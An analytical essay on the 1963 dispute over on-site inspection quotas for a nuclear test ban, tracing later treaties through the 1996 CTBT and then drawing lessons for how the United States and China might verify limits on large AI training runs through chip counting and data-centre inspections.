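| Usable yields | Up to about a kiloton in hard rock, several kilotons in a large cavity | Up to the megaton range |
| Likely military gain | Better small weapons, perhaps better triggers for hydrogen bombs | Lighter warheads for multiple-warhead missiles, anti-missile warheads, decoys, better small weapons |
| Who gains | Soviet Union only | Both, with three American tests for every Soviet one |

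The comprehensive ban would have been much better at slowing the development of nuclear weapons. Even if the Soviet Union had cheated, it would have carried out a third as many tests, and much smaller ones. It could not have openly tested a full-sized warhead before putting it on a missile.

The last row shows why the Chiefs could still prefer open testing. They wanted American superiority in every kind of nuclear weapon, and the United States could afford more tests than its rival. Under a ban, only the Soviet Union would have learned anything. McNamara answered that the leader gains more from a freeze than from a race in which the other side can catch up. Later events partly supported his view, since Soviet missiles also carried multiple warheads by the mid-1970s.

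The size of the quota hardly affects this comparison. It mattered only for explosions that produced a signal too weak or confused to identify.

Even three inspections a year would have posed a growing risk to a long series of secret tests. In the earlier case, there are 60 unidentified events a year, five of them tests, and inspectors choose sites at random and find proof at half the test sites they visit. Three inspections would expose the violator in 12 percent of years and seven in 26 percent. Over five years, the chance of at least one exposure rises to 47 percent with three inspections a year and 78 percent with seven. The four extra inspections were worth having, but a Soviet leader planning a long series of tests could not have counted on avoiding exposure with either number.

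### How long the ban might have lasted

A treaty can fail even if nobody cheats. In 1958 Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted that a ban with loopholes might increase tension, because neither side could be sure the other was not testing in secret. Something like this happened during the moratorium. In the spring of 1961 CIA director Allen Dulles told Kennedy that it would be a "matter of luck" whether American intelligence detected a small Soviet test, and by summer some in the American military were saying that Moscow was already cheating.

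Later mistakes show how such a quarrel could have started. The *General Summary* gives eight examples of events between 1966 and 1988 that various publications wrongly listed as Soviet nuclear tests. Three were earthquakes and five were chemical explosions. Many publications mistook an earthquake on 20 March 1976 for a nuclear test. Its magnitude was 5.0, about what the Balapan formula predicts for a five-kiloton bomb. Another catalogue included 38 events that were not nuclear tests, most or all of them chemical explosions.

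Under a ban, any of these could have led to an accusation. An inspection would then have protected the Soviet Union as much as the United States, by clearing a government that had done nothing wrong. Three a year would probably have been enough for cases like these, since even the 38 mistaken events average fewer than two a year over a quarter of a century. But people made these mistakes when they expected Soviet tests and knew where most took place. Under a ban, suspicion could have fallen on a mine or an earthquake anywhere in the country, and critics in Congress would have had a reason to demand an inspection each time.

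China was the most likely cause of a breakdown. It exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964, little more than a year after the Moscow talks, and by 1980 it had carried out 22 more tests in the atmosphere. France carried out dozens in the South Pacific. An agreement between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union would not have bound either country, and both would have been improving their weapons through tests that the superpowers could not carry out.

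American officials foresaw this. In February 1963 analysts at Foster's agency wanted an exit clause so that the United States would not be "trapped" in a treaty while China tested. They also hoped, mistakenly, that a ban would put pressure on China and France to stop testing early. McNamara did not share that hope. Three days later he told Kennedy that China was unlikely to sign, and that Moscow was no more likely to press Beijing than Washington was to join Moscow in pressing France.

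The limited treaty survived the Chinese and French tests because it restricted its members less. An American president could respond to a Chinese explosion by pointing to the tests under way in Nevada. Under a comprehensive ban he would have had no such tests to cite, and the Joint Chiefs would have pressed him to withdraw. Khrushchev's successors, who removed him two days before the Chinese test, might have faced similar demands from their own generals.

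The ban's value depends largely on how long it would have lasted. If it had collapsed at the end of 1964, it would have prevented 45 American tests and nine Soviet ones, which would not have been a turning point. If it had held until the end of 1968, it would have prevented 304 tests, minus any conducted in secret. By then monitoring would have been good enough to make the original dispute over inspections seem outdated, and the governments could have renewed the treaty with better means of verifying it.

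A collapse could also have put the United States at a disadvantage, because the Soviet Union might have been readier to resume testing, as it was in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission's readiness plan would have reduced this risk, but it would also have kept in place the people and equipment needed to end the ban at short notice.

### What officials could have known in 1963

Nobody in 1963 could have known how many tests would follow or how well seismologists would be able to identify them by the end of the decade. Seismologists at the time did not have the Balapan formula, and the Soviet Union had conducted only two underground nuclear tests. An official could reasonably doubt that distant instruments could identify a two-kiloton explosion.

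But there were good reasons to distrust the 1959 estimates. Air Force scientists had begun to question their own figures for small Soviet earthquakes. Burr and Montford write that the work was so highly classified that several years passed before a review found the error. Outside seismologists could have found it sooner if they had been allowed to see the work.

A Soviet report also suggested that explosions in Soviet rock might be much easier to detect than the Nevada data implied. In March 1960 the Soviets set off 660 tons of TNT in Kirgizia, in Central Asia, and reported seismic waves as strong as those of a five-kiloton nuclear test under RAINIER's conditions. Albert Latter, who had worked out the theory of decoupling, refused to accept the report because the Russians "have not given any confirmatory details." Richards and Zavales now find the report about right. Latter's objection was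 reasonable, but Washington could have asked for the details or proposed a joint experiment.

Project Vela's results of July 1962, which led Washington to ask for fewer inspections, confirmed that the rock around an explosion affected the strength of its seismic signal. Officials also had good advice on the military balance. In 1961 a panel under the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky found no urgent need to resume testing and expected the United States to stay ahead for some time without it. The long Soviet test series that followed narrowed the American lead, but McNamara still thought in July 1962 that a freeze would favour the United States.

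So the essential parts of McNamara's comparison were available in 1963. Officials knew that covert tests would have to be small or very elaborate, and that the United States was ahead in most kinds of weapon. Once the Chiefs had set their conditions that August, officials also knew that the alternative to a comprehensive ban was an aggressive programme of underground tests. On that evidence, a ban with three to five inspections was a better choice than the limited treaty for a government that wanted to slow the arms race, if it could expect the ban to last several years. There was much less reason to expect that. The ban was most likely to break down because of Chinese testing or because American and Soviet generals wanted to test again, and four more inspections a year on Soviet territory would have done little about either.

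## How later test ban negotiations handled inspections

After 1963 the Soviet Union again said that inspections were unnecessary, while the American position, according to a 1973 speech in the Congressional Record, did not change. Governments returned to the subject in the 1970s and 1990s but did not agree on a quota of inspections. They first limited the size of tests instead of banning them, then considered inspections that the host country could refuse, and finally let an international council decide whether to inspect.

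### An inspection the host may refuse

In 1966, Sweden suggested a way to avoid the dispute over the number of inspections. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes how it would have worked. A government that recorded a suspicious event in another country would send its evidence and ask for an explanation. The suspected government would reply with its own evidence, presumably to clear its name. If the reply was unconvincing or never came, the accuser could challenge the suspected government to admit inspectors. The suspected government could refuse, but the accuser could then leave the treaty after explaining its reasons to the UN Security Council.

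This kind of challenge inspection resembled the invitations that Arthur Lall had proposed in 1962. It needed no annual quota, because a host that may refuse a visit has little reason to limit how often others ask. The host would also have a reason not to refuse, since refusing would look like an admission of guilt.

The weak point is the remedy of ending the treaty, which punishes only a violator that would rather keep the treaty than test openly. An accuser that values the treaty may also tolerate one or two refused inspections before ending it.

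### A limit of 150 kilotons

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, and Andrei Gromyko agreed to seek a limit on the yield of underground tests. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the Soviet Union was pressing for a full ban, but the United States resisted, citing verification and the reliability of its stockpile. President Nixon was due to meet the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that summer, and they had no agreement on long-range missiles ready to sign. Their negotiators drew up the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in its place in five weeks, and the two leaders signed it on 3 July.

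The limit they chose had little to do with what instruments could measure. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviet side could answer, Kissinger learned that the defense secretary insisted on at least 150, so he raised the American figure. Seismic stations outside the testing country could have monitored any of these three limits. The limit took effect only in 1976, which gave both sides almost two years to test larger warheads first.

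American seismologists could detect a 150-kiloton Soviet explosion without inspectors, but they could estimate its yield only to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of measurements would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought this was accurate enough, because repeated tests above the 150-kiloton limit would show up. The arithmetic supports them if the errors are random. A 200-kiloton test has about a one in five chance of measuring under the limit, but the chance of five such tests all measuring under it is about one in 2,500.

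Some of the error was systematic. The American formula for converting magnitude into yield relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens seismic waves. When the United States exploded 80 kilotons in Alaska in 1965, the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Romney's reliance on Nevada data in 1959 had made Soviet explosions seem harder to identify than they were, and the same assumption now made legal Soviet tests look too large. An Air Force review panel accepted in 1977 that the formula needed correcting, but it recommended only about half the correction that the data supported, to avoid missing a violation. During the 1980s the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

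The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests from each distinct testing area, so that the other could calibrate its formula. But this exchange would take place only after ratification, and some senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately. The two sides did not exchange the data until June 1988.

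Successive presidents also had opposite reasons for leaving the treaty unratified. Jimmy Carter wanted a full ban, and feared that opponents would use a vote on the smaller treaty to attach conditions that would block the full one. Ronald Reagan wanted no further limits on testing. He asked for new verification talks based on CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable buried about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast it shortens reveals the yield.

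The Reagan administration expected CORRTEX to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. Seismologists could have come close to that by combining several kinds of wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is

F = K^(1/√n).

Combining three methods that are each accurate to a factor of two would give estimates accurate to a factor of about 1.5, and calibrating the test site would improve them further. In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that CORRTEX would not do significantly better than well-calibrated seismology. In a joint experiment that year, CORRTEX measured an American test in Nevada at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismologists, measuring from a distance, put the same test at 140 kilotons.

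CORRTEX could not police a full ban, because it works only if the host announces the test and lets foreigners drill beside it. A Pentagon official who had just left the administration said in 1988 that opponents of a ban welcomed this limitation, because time spent on CORRTEX delayed anything stricter. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that politics, not verification, held up the treaty. They had a side in the argument, since Paine worked for an environmental group that had helped to run seismic stations near the Soviet test site, but the official's remark is hard to explain unless their conclusion is right.

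A new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in June 1990 let each side send inspectors to any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, and use three seismic stations in the other's country. The treaty came into force on 11 December 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *TTBT*. The protocol needed no quota because the number of visits depended on how many large tests the host carried out. As UNIDIR points out, a comprehensive ban cannot work this way, because its inspectors have to look for explosions that nobody has announced.

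### Ten stations each

Carter sought his full ban in talks with the Soviet Union and Britain that formally opened in October 1977. The Soviet Union had already accepted Sweden's idea of challenge inspections. That December, Carter's advisers discussed whether to ask for an inspection quota as well.

Some officials had proposed only that a government refusing an inspection should have to justify the refusal. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, thought this gave the other side only a right to an explanation. In his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*, he suggested adding perhaps two or three mandatory inspections a year, which would "build confidence in the treaty and reassure likely Senate critics." The Joint Chiefs supported a small quota, as did the defense secretary, Harold Brown, who had calculated in 1958 that a control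 system needed about 650 posts. In 1977, U.S. officials were ready to ask for no more than the three inspections a year that Kennedy had refused to settle for in 1963.

Paul Warnke, who headed the American delegation, objected that an inspection quota would have little practical value and that Moscow would reject it. If Washington then dropped the demand, he warned, critics at home would call it a retreat. Cyrus Vance agreed, calling on-site verification "essentially cosmetic" in his *Memorandum From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter*. Carter sided with them and asked for a strong "right to challenge" and for black boxes.

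The delegation still asked the Soviet side what it thought of a quota. *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Warnke)* reports that Moscow would not consider any mandatory inspection. But it was willing to define the inspectors' rights in advance, and it agreed that a government should not refuse a request arbitrarily. Warnke's account shows that the Soviets refused only mandatory inspections, although the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to these documents states that they refused on-site inspections. By January 1978, according to a talking paper released by the Department of Defense, Warnke was recommending that Washington propose a form of voluntary inspection.

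That left more for seismic stations to do. Each would have a seismometer in a deep borehole, equipment to record or transmit its data, and devices to prevent tampering. Soviet staff could run the stations in the Soviet Union as long as the data arrived promptly and the Americans could be sure it was genuine. According to a British government paper in the online archive HKinTexts, improved American instruments outside the Soviet Union would be able to distinguish explosions from earthquakes down to between one and ten kilotons, depending on the rock. They would detect events a third as large but not identify them. Ten stations inside the country would make it possible to identify those smaller events too.

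The United States asked for ten stations in October 1978. The Soviet Union answered that a treaty meant to last only three years did not need any, but it offered to accept ten if the United States and Britain each took ten too. The United States accepted the general locations the Soviet Union proposed, but Britain would build only one station.

Britain is about one-ninetieth the size of the Soviet Union, and the stations there would have been nearly useless. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty national seismic stations* (1979) said that officials could probably find nine more harmless sites, some so noisy that Moscow would learn something new from them only if a test took place within a few tens of kilometres. Officials understood that the Soviet Union wanted "equal obligations" for political reasons. They also thought that six stations in the Soviet Union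 would be technically acceptable, but worried that asking for fewer than ten could make the treaty harder to ratify in Washington. The three governments had dropped the inspection quota but were now arguing about the number of stations, and the Senate was again influencing the figure.

In April 1979 Vance called the situation a "deadlock," according to the State Department. He thought the British would have to move more than halfway towards the Soviet position. The American ambassador in London advised him to wait for the coming election and warned that a Conservative government would mainly want to protect Britain's future as a nuclear power. Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won in May.

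The two superpowers also disagreed about how long the treaty should last. Moscow had first wanted it to end automatically if China and France did not join within three years. Washington preferred to give each country a right to withdraw. Soviet negotiators replied that Chinese testing would put the Soviet Union under the most pressure to withdraw, and that it would then take the blame for wrecking the treaty. The Soviets also wanted the moratorium on peaceful nuclear explosions to expire after three years of talks on how to permit them. Warnke assumed that it would expire even if those talks failed.

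The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 made all of this harder. Earlier that year, the United States had proposed putting one of its own seismic stations in the Russian city of Obninsk without waiting for a treaty, and the Soviets had accepted. Van der Vink and Paine report that the United States then backed out because export controls imposed after the invasion covered the equipment. According to the State Department, American officials in March 1980 cited Afghanistan and Thatcher's personal opposition as reasons not to conclude a treaty. The talks ended that year.

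Sykes and Evernden say the dispute over verification was the main obstacle, as it had been in 1963. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, blames the changes of government in London and Washington. Verification explains the delay in 1979 better than it explains the final failure, because a British government that wanted the treaty could have accepted nine unnecessary seismometers.

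### A council of 51

Under Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet Union stopped testing for nineteen months starting in August 1985 and began allowing foreign seismic stations on its territory. After the Cold War, governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva and opened it for signature in September 1996. It bans every nuclear explosion, however small.

The treaty's monitoring network uses seismometers, underwater microphones, sensors for very low-pitched sounds in the air, and instruments that collect radioactive particles and gases. The full design has 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Each host country owns and operates its own stations, much as the two sides agreed in January 1963, and an international centre gives every member equal access to the data. The network was 90 percent complete by March 2024, according to Robert Floyd, who heads the test ban organisation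 in Vienna (Floyd, 2024, *Statement From CTBTO Executive Secretary Dr Robert Floyd*).

Any member may request an inspection, using data from the network, its own national technical means, or both. The treaty encourages it to ask the suspected government for an explanation first. The deadlines in the treaty text (FAS, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty*) are short because the aftershocks and radioactive gases that inspectors look for soon fade.

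| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The organisation's director-general informs the suspected government and asks it to explain |
| 72 hours after being asked | The suspected government replies |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive |
| 25 days after approval | The team reports, and continues unless a majority of the council votes to stop |
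| 60 days | The inspection ends, unless a majority of the council extends it by up to 70 days |

The Executive Council has 51 members, and at least 30 must vote for an inspection, so an abstention counts as a vote against. The accusing and suspected states may join the debate but not vote. North America and Western Europe together hold ten seats, so an American request would need about twenty votes from other regions even if all US allies supported it. To block an inspection, a suspected government would have to persuade about twenty members not to vote for it.

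The treaty's protocol limits the search area to 1,000 square kilometres, twice what the West asked for in April 1963 and five times the old Soviet figure of 200 square kilometres. No two points in the area can be more than 50 kilometres apart. An ellipse of that length could be about 25 kilometres wide. Inspectors need a further majority vote to drill.

Several rules protect the inspected country. It may shield sensitive installations, but it must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance in some other way. If a government makes a frivolous or abusive request, the council can suspend its right to make more. No country has to accept two inspections at once, which loosely limits how many it can face in a year. Six inspections of 60 days would fit, or two of the maximum 130 days and part of a third. More would fit if teams finished early.

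### Why the 1996 treaty is not in force

The treaty takes effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it. Although the negotiators had removed the host country's veto over inspections, this rule lets any of the 44 keep the treaty from taking effect. Nine of those ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed the treaty, but India, Pakistan and North Korea have not.

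The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48 in October 1999, mostly along party lines. Opponents argued that very small tests could escape detection and that the United States might one day need to test to keep its weapons reliable. More inspections could have helped with the first objection but not the second. Similarly, more inspections in 1963 would not have satisfied Joint Chiefs who wanted to keep testing. Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, after Vladimir Putin pointed out that the United States had never ratified the treaty.

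*The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech given on 9 October by Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, describes new American accusations that China and Russia have carried out very small nuclear tests. In response, President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, which stopped in 1992, "on an equal basis." The most specific accusation is that China secretly set off an explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. Data from the treaty's monitoring network and other civilian stations are inconclusive.

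The inspectors proposed in 1963 would have investigated this kind of event. If the treaty had been in force in 2020, Washington could have requested an inspection, though it would have had to show the council some evidence. If 30 council members had agreed, a team could have reached China within six days. Because the treaty is not in force, no country has the right to request an inspection. In the meantime, Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary measures at their test sites, an idea his association first proposed in 2005.

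### Could the negotiators of 1963 have done without a quota?

| | Who decides that an inspection happens | What limits abuse | What held up the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western proposal, 1963 | The other side, up to seven times a year | The quota, and the host's aircraft and observers | The number, the rules and opposition to a full ban |
| Threshold treaty with its 1990 protocol | The other side, at announced tests above 35 kilotons | Inspectors go only to declared tests | Mainly politics, helped by doubts about measuring yields |
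| Talks of 1977 to 1980 | The host, though it should not refuse arbitrarily | The host's right to refuse | British seismic stations, then changes of government and Afghanistan |
| Treaty of 1996 | Thirty of 51 council members | The vote, one inspection at a time, and penalties for false alarms | Politics, through nine missing ratifications |

Later arrangements did not need a quota, but they depended on conditions that did not exist in 1963. Carter's advisers could treat inspections as cosmetic because seismologists had become much better at recognising earthquakes without inspections. When Kuznetsov raised inspection by invitation in 1962, Dean rejected it at once, and any senator worried about secret tests would have agreed with him.

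An international vote would have been just as hard to arrange. In 1961 the Soviet Union wanted the control organisation to have three heads, one each from the communist, Western and neutral countries, each with a veto. The United States would have had to rely on neutral governments that mostly doubted its case for inspections.

Replacing the quota would also not have settled the main disagreement, which was whether inspectors could enter a country against its government's wishes. Under a quota, Moscow would have given up its right to refuse visits in return for a limit on their number. No other arrangement on offer in 1963 gave both governments something they had said they needed.

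The negotiators could, however, have limited the visits without naming an annual figure, by allowing only one inspection at a time. In April 1963 the West wanted up to six weeks at each site, so this rule would have permitted at most eight full-length inspections a year. Kennedy could have told the Senate that the treaty contained no quota, while Khrushchev assured his colleagues that they would never have more than one foreign team in the country at a time. But Soviet officials could also have calculated that the rule allowed eight inspections a year, more than the three they had offered.

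## What the dispute implies for verified limits on AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) opens with the numbers seven and three before asking how the United States and China might check limits on each other's AI. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out that no seismologist produced either number. Each government made a political judgement about how much uncertainty it could accept, and he expects governments to do the same with AI. He is right, although the American figure also depended loosely on how many events seismologists expected to leave unidentified.

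A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that adjusts them until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetical operations it takes. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. People often learn what a model can do only after training it, so regulators use the size of the run as a proxy for danger. They set a compute threshold, and runs above it face extra rules. Runs of this size need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. In a data-centre inspection, officials visit the building, count the chips and compare the total with the operator's records.

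Daley tests his argument on an imagined agreement. The United States and China would declare in advance every training run above a set size, and forbid any that was not declared and monitored. Laboratories, cloud companies and data-centre operators would keep tamper-evident records. A joint technical office would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if it suspected a breach. The purpose is to warn each country of what the other is doing, so neither would have to stop developing AI. In this respect it resembles the 1990 protocol on announced nuclear tests more than the ban Kennedy wanted. Daley thinks both governments might accept the agreement if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. A government that did expect this would have little reason to join while it was ahead.

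His main claim is that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse in AI. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, which opponents in the other country use to demand more access, and that demand increases the fear of spying. Better analysis may not help, because software that can find a forbidden run in harmless-looking data can also work out a laboratory's schedule from the same data, perhaps years later.

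The events of 1963 fit only part of this. Moscow restricted access because it feared spying, and American senators seized on the remaining doubts. But better seismology reduced the American demand from a maximum of 20 inspections to seven. Seismometers revealed almost nothing about the Soviet Union except how its ground moved, so better ones were no more useful for spying. Daley's circle is a serious problem for AI only if the monitoring equipment reveals secrets.

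### What outsiders could see and inspectors could check

A nuclear explosion sends seismic waves across borders whether or not the government responsible wants it to. A training run produces no such signal. Outsiders can see a large building, its power supply and its cooling equipment, but these may look much the same whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for customers (inference).

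*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared computing is what its owners say it is, and that there is no undeclared large-scale computing at known or hidden data centres. Several kinds of evidence could serve as the equivalent of an unidentified seismic event.

| Suspicious sign | Possible innocent explanation | What an inspector would check |
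|---|---|---|
| An undeclared building that uses a great deal of power | Another industry, or ordinary computing | Whether it contains AI chips, and how many |
| Chips missing from a register | Breakage, resale or bad bookkeeping | Serial numbers, storerooms, proof of destruction |
| Computing time that a data centre's records do not explain | Idle machines or poor records | Logs, power use, and a sample of the declared work run again |
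| A report from an employee | A misunderstanding or a grudge | Documents and the accounts of other staff |
| A model better than the declared runs can explain | A more efficient training method | The records of how its developers trained it |

Most of the suspicious signals at issue in the test ban talks came from earthquakes, which involved nothing secret, whereas even a harmless data centre belongs to a company, an army or an intelligence agency. Daley notes that an inspector checking one training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which buildings are used for national security work. Even an inspection that finds nothing therefore harms the host more than a visit to an earthquake zone would have harmed the Soviet Union.

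At a known data centre, inspectors could use what Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what the chips did, inspectors check samples of it, and the operator then shows that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a violation. The lower the threshold, the stricter the check must be. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit in these proposals, has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If the chips run at half their top speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 280,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 percent of the total, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99 percent of the computing time to rule one out. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, they would need to account for only 87 percent.

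Smaller hidden data centres are harder to find. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates how easily governments could find sites of different sizes. The table shows these estimates alongside the time each site would need for two sizes of run, again with chips at half their top speed.

| H100s at the site | How hard it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
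|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Easy | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | Perhaps quite difficult | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | Difficult | 2 years | 200 years |

A site with 1,000 chips might escape notice. It could break a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need three years to break a limit of 10²⁶. A higher threshold also made monitoring look much easier in 1958, when scientists were planning the control posts for a test ban.

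After 1963, better seismology made inspections less necessary, but limits on AI could become harder to verify over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, a violator could get the same result with a twenty-seventh of the chips, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

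Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. A violator could spread a training run over several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each, but would still need to obtain the chips. According to Scher and colleagues, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. The test ban negotiators had no equivalent, and tried to detect explosions rather than count every bomb that might cause one. A register of chips would still miss those that left the factories before tracking began, and China has a growing supply chain of its own.

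### An invented quota for data centres

The detection formula from the test ban dispute shows what a quota of data-centre inspections could achieve. As an invented example, suppose satellites and power records point to 40 suspicious buildings in a country, one of which contains a hidden training site, and a treaty allows four inspections a year. If inspectors choose at random, they have a 10 percent chance of visiting the right building in the first year.

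Seismographs record a new set of earthquakes every year, so learning that last year's suspicious event was natural doesn't help inspectors judge this year's. But data centres stay where they are, so inspectors can cross off the buildings they have already visited. The table shows how much this matters over ten years.

| Situation | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
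| A new list of 40 suspicious events each year, one of them a violation | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| The same 40 buildings, with the hidden site never moving | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| The same buildings, but inspectors find proof only during a three-month run each year | 2.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

The last row is low because the owner of a training run can remove the evidence. An underground explosion leaves radioactive rock that nobody can remove. When a training run ends, its owner can copy the weights elsewhere, delete the records and put the chips to lawful work. Inspectors who arrive a month later may find an ordinary data centre. Daley says that catching a run after its owner has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning."

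An agreement can avoid much of this problem by forbidding undeclared chips as well as undeclared runs. The hidden site then violates the agreement every day it exists, whatever the chips are doing, so the second row applies instead of the third. A violator could respond by moving the chips to a building that inspectors had already visited. Inspectors would then have to revisit or seal old sites, and they could no longer count on reaching 100 percent.

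Splitting the work among five of the 40 buildings would increase the violator's risk, because inspectors would have a 43 percent chance of visiting at least one of them in the first year. But smaller sites use less power, and many more ordinary buildings look like them. If the list of suspicious buildings grew to 400, the chance would fall to 5 percent. As with seismic events in 1963, shortening the list could help more than adding a few inspections.

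### What current proposals ask for

Scher and Thiergart considered how the United States and China could check each other when the violator is a well-funded state. They found that most of the technical tools would need years of research. A chip could report its own location, for example, but a government that extracted the chip's secret key could make it appear to be somewhere else. They concluded that physical access can often replace tools that are not ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also restrict the cables between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to run a finished model but too little for the groups to train a new one together.

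The weaker the monitoring technology, the more access inspectors need. The West made a similar exchange in January 1963, when it asked for a larger search area after dropping its demand for control posts.

Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. They expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until engineers have done much more work on them. The human layers are available now, but nobody knows how well they would work.

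Several weak layers of verification can add up to a strong system if they fail independently. If each of six layers had a 30 percent chance of exposing a violation, together they would expose it 88 percent of the time. With only the three human layers, the chance falls to 66 percent. Even that may be too high, because whistleblowing and interviews both depend on the loyalty of the same employees, and a government that chose its staff carefully could weaken both.

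The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States is the most demanding. It aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. It would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which some models had already exceeded by 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Each country would have 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Countries would update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Monitoring would be continuous, so these facilities would have no annual inspection quota.

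Governments have accepted inspection on a far larger scale than seven visits a year. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Panda and McKeon (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, warn against treating these inspections as arms control. The IAEA checks that civil nuclear programmes stay civil, whereas arms control treaties let states check limits they have agreed with each other. The IAEA's work shows that frequent inspection is practical, but not that rivals would admit each other to their most valuable laboratories. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles is a closer precedent. According to Scher and colleagues, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and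 weigh or scan the vehicles that came out, but they could not enter the factories.

The draft is weaker where a country may be hiding something. It allows challenge inspections only if an Executive Council approves them by consensus, and the council's only members at first would be the United States and China. As worded, this would let either country block an inspection of its own territory, which is the veto that Soviet negotiators asked for in 1959. The 1996 test ban treaty gives the accused state no veto. The drafters want each power to keep looking for violations with its own intelligence services, and a refusal would arouse suspicion. But if inspections require the suspect's consent, they give little protection against hidden sites.

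Writers also disagree about whether machines could replace inspectors. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argues that cryptography could let one country prove to another that it had run an agreed check on its private data without revealing the data. *If you can't trust then verify*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts that rivals will ever trust the same chips, because each would fear that the other had tampered with them. It treats physical inspection as something adversaries can accept. Khrushchev, by contrast, was still willing in July 1963 to accept sealed seismic black boxes but not inspectors. Unlike a seismometer, a modern chip is too complex for both sides to understand completely. Cryptography can limit what a check reveals, but somebody still has to confirm that the check covers all the chips and that the hardware is genuine.

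### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Panda and McKeon, both nuclear specialists, think the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is often misleading but useful on verification. In their experience, politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has. Others are more sceptical. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose technology and thinks the contest is over chips, factories, talent and energy.

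That is a good argument against trying to limit AI as a whole, but the proposals for verification mostly rely on counting one of those inputs, the chips. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) raise a more troublesome objection in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, where they point out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements. Under the 1987 missile treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Inspectors can verify a limit on computation by counting chips and checking electricity bills, but the amount of computation is only a rough guide to what governments are worried about.

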